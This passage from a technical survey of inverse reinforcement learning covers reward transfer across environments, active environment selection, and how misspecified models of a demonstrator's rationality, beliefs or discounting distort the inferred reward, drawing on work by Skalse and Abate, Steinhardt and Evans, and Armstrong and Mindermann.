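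The theory does not account for this advantage. A single environment of this size can reveal about 80 directions of the reward and the list had only 10 environments, so the guarantee for taking them in turn is at least as good as the one for active selection. Active selection also did best without the warm-up that the theorem requires. With its best selection rule, a variant that chose all 100 environments before seeing any demonstration scored 12.64 on the arbitrarily diverse lists. So for transfer to unseen environments, the gain came almost entirely from knowing the dynamics rather than from adapting to what the demonstrator did.

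The angles did not predict the results either. The second principal angle between environments averaged about 33° on the arbitrarily diverse lists and only about 2° on the uniformly diverse ones, where Villin and colleagues had aimed for 45°. By Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first theorem, the larger angle should allow better transfer, but every method did worse on the arbitrarily diverse lists. The theorem gives an upper limit based on two environments, so these results don't contradict it. They suggest that the angle between pairs is a crude guide when a learner has ten environments and few recordings.

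### When the copied policy did better

Behavioural cloning beat IRL when each had a single environment. On both kinds of list, the worst loss was about a fifth higher with IRL than with cloning, although only the IRL learner could replan for each new environment. The impossibility theorems did not establish how often a reward that fits one environment transfers badly. In these tests, it happened often enough to make cloning the better choice for a learner with one environment.

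Replanning can worsen the effect of an error in the inferred reward, because the planner searches for whatever that reward overrates. This is why, in the noisy version of the two doors, an agent that planned with a reward of 100 for room G and −89.1 for door a did far worse than a clone, which repeats what the demonstrator did instead of searching for high reward.

The test problems probably also favoured cloning. Villin and colleagues drew a random reward for each state-action pair. An action's immediate reward therefore stays the same when the dynamics change, so a copied policy keeps some of its value in any environment. Cloning would probably have done worse if the rewards had depended only on reaching certain states, as with the two rooms.

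RIME's scores help separate the benefit of varied demonstrations from the benefit of inferring a reward. On the uniformly diverse lists, copying from many environments instead of one cut the loss from 15.05 to 4.91, and active IRL cut it further to 2.86. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a reward. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, RIME did worse than the simple clone, and IRL on each environment in turn did only slightly better than the clone, so the learner needed both a reward and a good choice of environments.

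### What an unsolvable maze reveals

Villin and colleagues also used a list of 100 mazes, each on a 7-by-7 grid, where the demonstrator earns a reward for waiting on any of three goal squares. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 recordings to perform as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

The active rule often chose mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. Half the mazes on the list were like this, so some of these choices are unsurprising, but such mazes can be informative. With no goal to reach, the entropy-regularised demonstrator wanders at random. Each episode ends after 100 steps, so an even split between actions at the last step shows that all the actions in a square have the same reward. An even split one step earlier shows that neighbouring squares have the same reward too. Working backwards in this way, the observer can conclude that the reward is the same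 everywhere the demonstrator can go. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator mostly heads for a goal and waits there, which reveals much less about the other squares.

Such a maze would be less useful to a learner told in advance that only three squares carry a reward. Here the learner had to consider a separate reward for each of 245 square-action pairs, and it mostly had to learn that nearly all of these rewards were zero.

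A person would be a less useful demonstrator in a maze with no way out. Someone who sees that the goals are out of reach may stop moving or search the walls for a gap, and a learner that expects random wandering would wrongly infer a preference from either. Villin and colleagues computed their demonstrators' policies from the true reward and gave the learner $\lambda$ and the dynamics. The problems were small enough to list every state, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each environment whenever it updates the reward. The researchers suggest extending the method with neural networks but have not tested this.

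### One known target

A learner that knows where it will act needs less information. In the bound above, the bias is zero if the demonstrations reveal every direction of the reward that affects behaviour in the target environment, even if other directions remain unknown. For example, with the original doors alone, a learner can predict how a demonstrator will respond to a fee for door a.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer to a given target. According to Villin and colleagues, it gives guarantees for a finite number of recordings from one source environment, provided the recordings cover the situations that come up in the target. Coverage is not enough without some further assumption about the reward. For example, a demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ uses both doors and enters both rooms, so the recordings cover everything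 an agent could meet after a swap. But the recordings still fit rewards that lead the agent to the wrong door.

If the learner can get no more demonstrations, it has to choose among the rewards that fit the ones it has. Villin and colleagues cite two papers by Lazzati and Metelli that look for a choice robust to this ambiguity when the demonstrator has no entropy bonus: the paper on reward centroids and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2026).

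In the two-door example, suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 1 and that the learner has watched only the $\lambda=1$ demonstrator with the original doors. After the swap, the rewards that fit what it saw range from one that makes door a better by 3.1 to one that makes door b better by 2.7. An agent that always takes door b could lose 3.1, and one that always takes door a could lose 2.7. A cautious agent that takes door a 53% of the time loses at most about 1.4 on average, whichever reward is true. This roughly halves the possible loss, but the agent still takes the wrong door about half the time. A few dozen recordings of the demonstrator with the swapped doors would prevent those mistakes.

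## What the demonstrator's mistakes do to the inferred reward

So far, the learner has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. In the two-door example, it knew that the demonstrator follows the softmax with $\lambda=1$. Premise 4 of the transfer argument assumes that the learner has this kind of knowledge about any suboptimal demonstrator.

Suppose instead that the learner watches visitors who each use the doors once, and that the signs on the doors are swapped. Door a leads to room G as before, but its sign says H. The visitors want to reach G, so 71% of them take door b and end up in H. A learner that allows only state rewards, and assumes that the visitors know where the doors lead, infers that the reward for H is 1 higher than the reward for G. In a building with correct signs, the visitors would go to G, but an agent that plans with the inferred reward would go to H.

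IRL infers the reward from behaviour by inverting a model of the demonstrator. If the model leaves out a cause of the behaviour, such as a false belief, the learner can only account for that cause's effects by changing the reward.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person: which actions the person can take, what the person knows, and what the person is planning. If someone takes the stairs because they have no key to the lift, a learner that thinks they could have taken the lift may infer that they like stairs. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew may infer that they wanted a walk. An agent that planned with this reward would go for a walk even if there was an open café next door.

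Assuming the wrong discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose a person can have a prize worth 6 now or a prize worth 10 one step later, and discounts by half at each step. The later prize is worth 5 to them now, so with $\lambda=1$ they take the immediate one 73% of the time. A learner that knows the value of the immediate prize but assumes $\gamma=0.9$ solves $6-0.9y=1$ for the later prize's value $y$ and gets about 5.6. In a new environment that offers both prizes at once, the person would prefer the 10, but the learner picks the 6.

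Steinhardt and Evans simulated a subtler case. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. One learner assumed that she was optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she did write it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started.

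A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the first day of delay reduces a value much more than later days do. To someone who discounts this way, working tomorrow looks much easier than working today, every day until the deadline. This learner never became confident that Alice did not care about the paper. If the deadline moved to today, Alice would start work, but an agent that planned with the first learner's estimate from day six would leave the paper unwritten.

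A learner can predict a person's behavior accurately and still infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. A method that selects models by accuracy may therefore choose the wrong reward. If a shortcut to the goal then opens, the person will take it, but an agent with the wrong reward will keep doing the boring work.

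One could object that how people work shows their goals, so with enough detailed data the better model should predict their behavior more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but point out that simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

### The wrong temperature

Some errors about the demonstrator do little harm. Suppose a demonstrator picks option A over option B 80% of the time. Under the softmax, the gap in value is

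$$\lambda\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39\,\lambda.$$

Many papers use the inverse temperature $1/\lambda$, which is higher for more consistent demonstrators. If the learner assumes an inverse temperature of 1 but the true value is 2, it infers a reward gap of 1.39 when the actual gap is 0.69.

This matters when the learner weighs the gap against something it knows from another source. Suppose option A now uses extra fuel, equivalent to a loss of 1.0 on the same scale, and an engineer has told the learner this. The learner still chooses A because the gap it inferred, 1.39, is more than 1.0. It expects to gain 0.39, but the true gap is 0.69, so it loses 0.31.

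The error cancels if the learner infers the cost from the same demonstrator. A demonstrator with an inverse temperature of 2 avoids a cost of 1.0 about 88% of the time, so the learner infers a cost of 2.0. It then compares this with the inferred reward of 1.39 and correctly declines to incur the cost. The comparison is correct because every inferred number is twice its true size. This holds under any dynamics, because doubling a reward function does not change its optimal policies.

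The cancellation requires the same temperature in every choice. It fails if the learner combines recordings of a careful person and a careless one without allowing for the difference, or if one person was in a hurry for only some of the choices.

### What the common models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors about the demonstrator are harmless. In their setup, the learner assumes one model of the demonstrator, but a different model produces the behaviour. They judge whether the inferred reward is still good enough by one of two standards. The first requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the second, which is stricter, requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Both compare the rewards in the demonstrator's own environment.

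| Demonstrator that the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Wrong $\lambda$ only |
| Optimal | None | None |

A wrong temperature can be tolerated because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which does not affect the ranking. If small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, a useful model has to respond to scale. Otherwise, it would predict the same behaviour for any reward as for that reward shrunk almost to zero. Every reward would then produce the same behaviour, and observers could learn nothing from it. Skalse and Abate expect the same pattern in many models beyond the ones they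 studied.

The first entry in the table covers people who make all sorts of mistakes as long as they usually do the best thing, but it is less useful for transfer. For example, a person might pick the better of two options 60% of the time, whatever is at stake, so they choose an apple over a pear as often as they choose a medicine they need over a placebo. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a temperature of 1 infers a reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. It makes the right choice each time, but it is indifferent in a new environment where it has to give up either the apple or the medicine.

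Confusing the two noisy models can also distort the inferred reward, because only an entropy-regularised demonstrator values having many options later. Suppose room H offers ten options, each with a reward of 0, and G offers its usual reward of 1. With $\lambda=1$, the ten options add a bonus of $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the value of H, so the entropy-regularised demonstrator takes door b 76% of the time. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational infers that H is better than G by 1.3.

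Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models tolerates an error in the assumed dynamics, or an error in the discount factor unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes. A demonstrator with a false belief about the dynamics acts as if the dynamics were different, so the theorem covers the visitors who trusted the wrong signs. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every possible reward, however small the error, but not that a small error usually does much damage.

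### Goals and irrationality

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's mistakes along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never be enough for this. They consider a learner that knows the environment and the demonstrator's entire policy, so further observation would teach it nothing, but that assumes nothing about the demonstrator's rationality.

A person can be modeled as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)=\pi$.

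Every reward $R$ is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because one can choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. Without further assumptions, the learner therefore knows nothing about the reward and has no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the learner follows, some reward makes the learner's loss at least half of the greatest possible loss. If one option is worth 1 and another −1, for example, the wrong choice loses 2, and tossing a coin still loses 1 on average.

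Few people would take seriously a planner that ignores its reward, and the usual way to exclude contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity), and give three pairs that explain any policy $\pi$:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
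- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward $R_\pi$ for doing what $\pi$ prescribes;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward $-R_\pi$.

A program for any of these three pairs needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few more instructions. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward produces $\pi$. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation. An agent that adopted the first reward would have no reason to prefer any action. With the second reward, it would copy the person in every situation, and with the third, it would do anything except what the person did.

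Suppose the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is the planner $p$ with the reward $R$. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward the way $p$ treats its negative. Then $(-p,-R)$ also produces exactly the same policy, and a program for it is only slightly longer. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and sometimes lapses behaves just like someone who wants to be ill and is very bad at pursuing that goal. Observing the person in more environments doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because they make the same predictions in every environment. The results on learning from several environments avoid this problem only because they assume that the learner knows the planner.

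In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, so a policy alone probably does not determine which behavior is irrational.

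The conclusion hardly depends on this conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as possible, it would be no simpler than the degenerate pairs, and its mirror image would still be about as simple.

A more serious caveat is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as taking a negative or finding the best action. This seems fair, since one would have to know the right answer already to design a language that they exclude.

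### Assumptions and other evidence

People do infer each other's goals, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will let a learner infer the rest from data.

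Even a weak assumption can exclude some bad explanations. If the learner assumes that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, it can rule out that the person who wants to be healthy actually wants to be ill. But this assumption doesn't exclude $R_\pi$, because anyone who follows $\pi$ is perfectly rational under $R_\pi$. To exclude $R_\pi$, the learner needs an assumption about the reward itself, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

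Another option is to use other evidence about what people want, such as what they say. Steinhardt and Evans also mention proposals to rely on choices that people make after taking time, consulting experts or trying out the options. To show why this is needed, they give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue to smoke even if a fully effective treatment existed. A reward for smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, so tests in new environments would seem to confirm it. But if Bob would rather not be a smoker, this reward doesn't describe what he values, and an assistant that planned with it would still offer him cigarettes.

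People's statements about their preferences can also mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A learner therefore needs a model of how statements relate to preferences, just as it needs one for actions. Statements are still useful as extra evidence if they mislead in different ways than actions do.

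In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate report mixed results from two ways researchers have tried to make the demonstrator model more accurate: adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the demonstrator model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges.

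### When small mistakes cause small losses

If the demonstrator's mistakes are small enough, some of the transfer guarantees survive with an extra term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the demonstrator's score differs by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ from that of an ideal demonstrator. This has to hold under every reward that the learner considers, and not only under the true one. For a reward learned from two environments, the limit on the loss under any new dynamics becomes

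$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

which is the earlier limit with $4\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ added to $\hat\varepsilon$. More recordings reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but not the added term.

The limit grows only in proportion to the mistakes, but the factor can be very large. When the angle $\theta_2$ between the environments is 1°, the formula multiplies $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ by more than 50,000, before counting $\eta$ and $\sigma$.

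The two-state example shows that rare mistakes can lead the learner to infer the reversed reward. In state 0 of the second environment, the demonstrator takes action 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Suppose that on 0.9% of its choices in that state, the demonstrator slips and takes action 0, whichever action it intended. The recordings then fit the reversed reward exactly, and collecting more of them makes the learner more confident in it.

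If the same slip also occurs in the first environment, it does almost no harm. Actions have no effect there, so the learner sees the slip in isolation and attributes it to a small reward for action 0. When it subtracts that reward from what it sees in the second environment, it correctly infers that state 1 is better. A mistake repeated in every environment can therefore do less harm than one that occurs in only one.

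Villin and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the demonstrator behaves exactly as an ideal demonstrator with a slightly different reward would, and that this reward is the same in every environment on the learner's list. The assumption is meant to cover a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, or more or less random than the learner assumes. Their limit on the loss grows by an amount proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality, so the inferred reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, and more demonstrations cannot improve on that.

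A steady habit, such as a slight preference for the left-hand door, fits this assumption because it acts like a small reward for using that door. A false belief usually doesn't fit it. For example, the visitors behaved as if they preferred H when the signs were wrong, but they would behave as if they preferred G if the signs were correct, so no single reward on the rooms explains both behaviors.

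The different reward also has to be very close to the true one. Villin and colleagues require the distance between them, in the directions that the demonstrations can reveal, to be at most $1/R$. Here $R$ is $\eta B_\phi H(H+1)$, where $\eta$ is the inverse temperature, $B_\phi$ limits the size of the features and $H$ is the number of steps in a recording. In their experiments, $\eta=20$, $B_\phi=1$ and $H=100$, so the distance can be at most about 0.000005, for rewards whose own length is at most 1. The guarantee would therefore not cover a learner that was wrong about the temperature by a factor of two, as in the 80% example. The condition is evidently much stricter than transfer requires, because a reward of twice the right size has the same optimal policies in every environment.

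Neither paper's experiments test these extensions, because both used simulated, ideal demonstrators. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Manu Orsini and colleagues, which found that human demonstrations differ observably from ones generated from the standard models.
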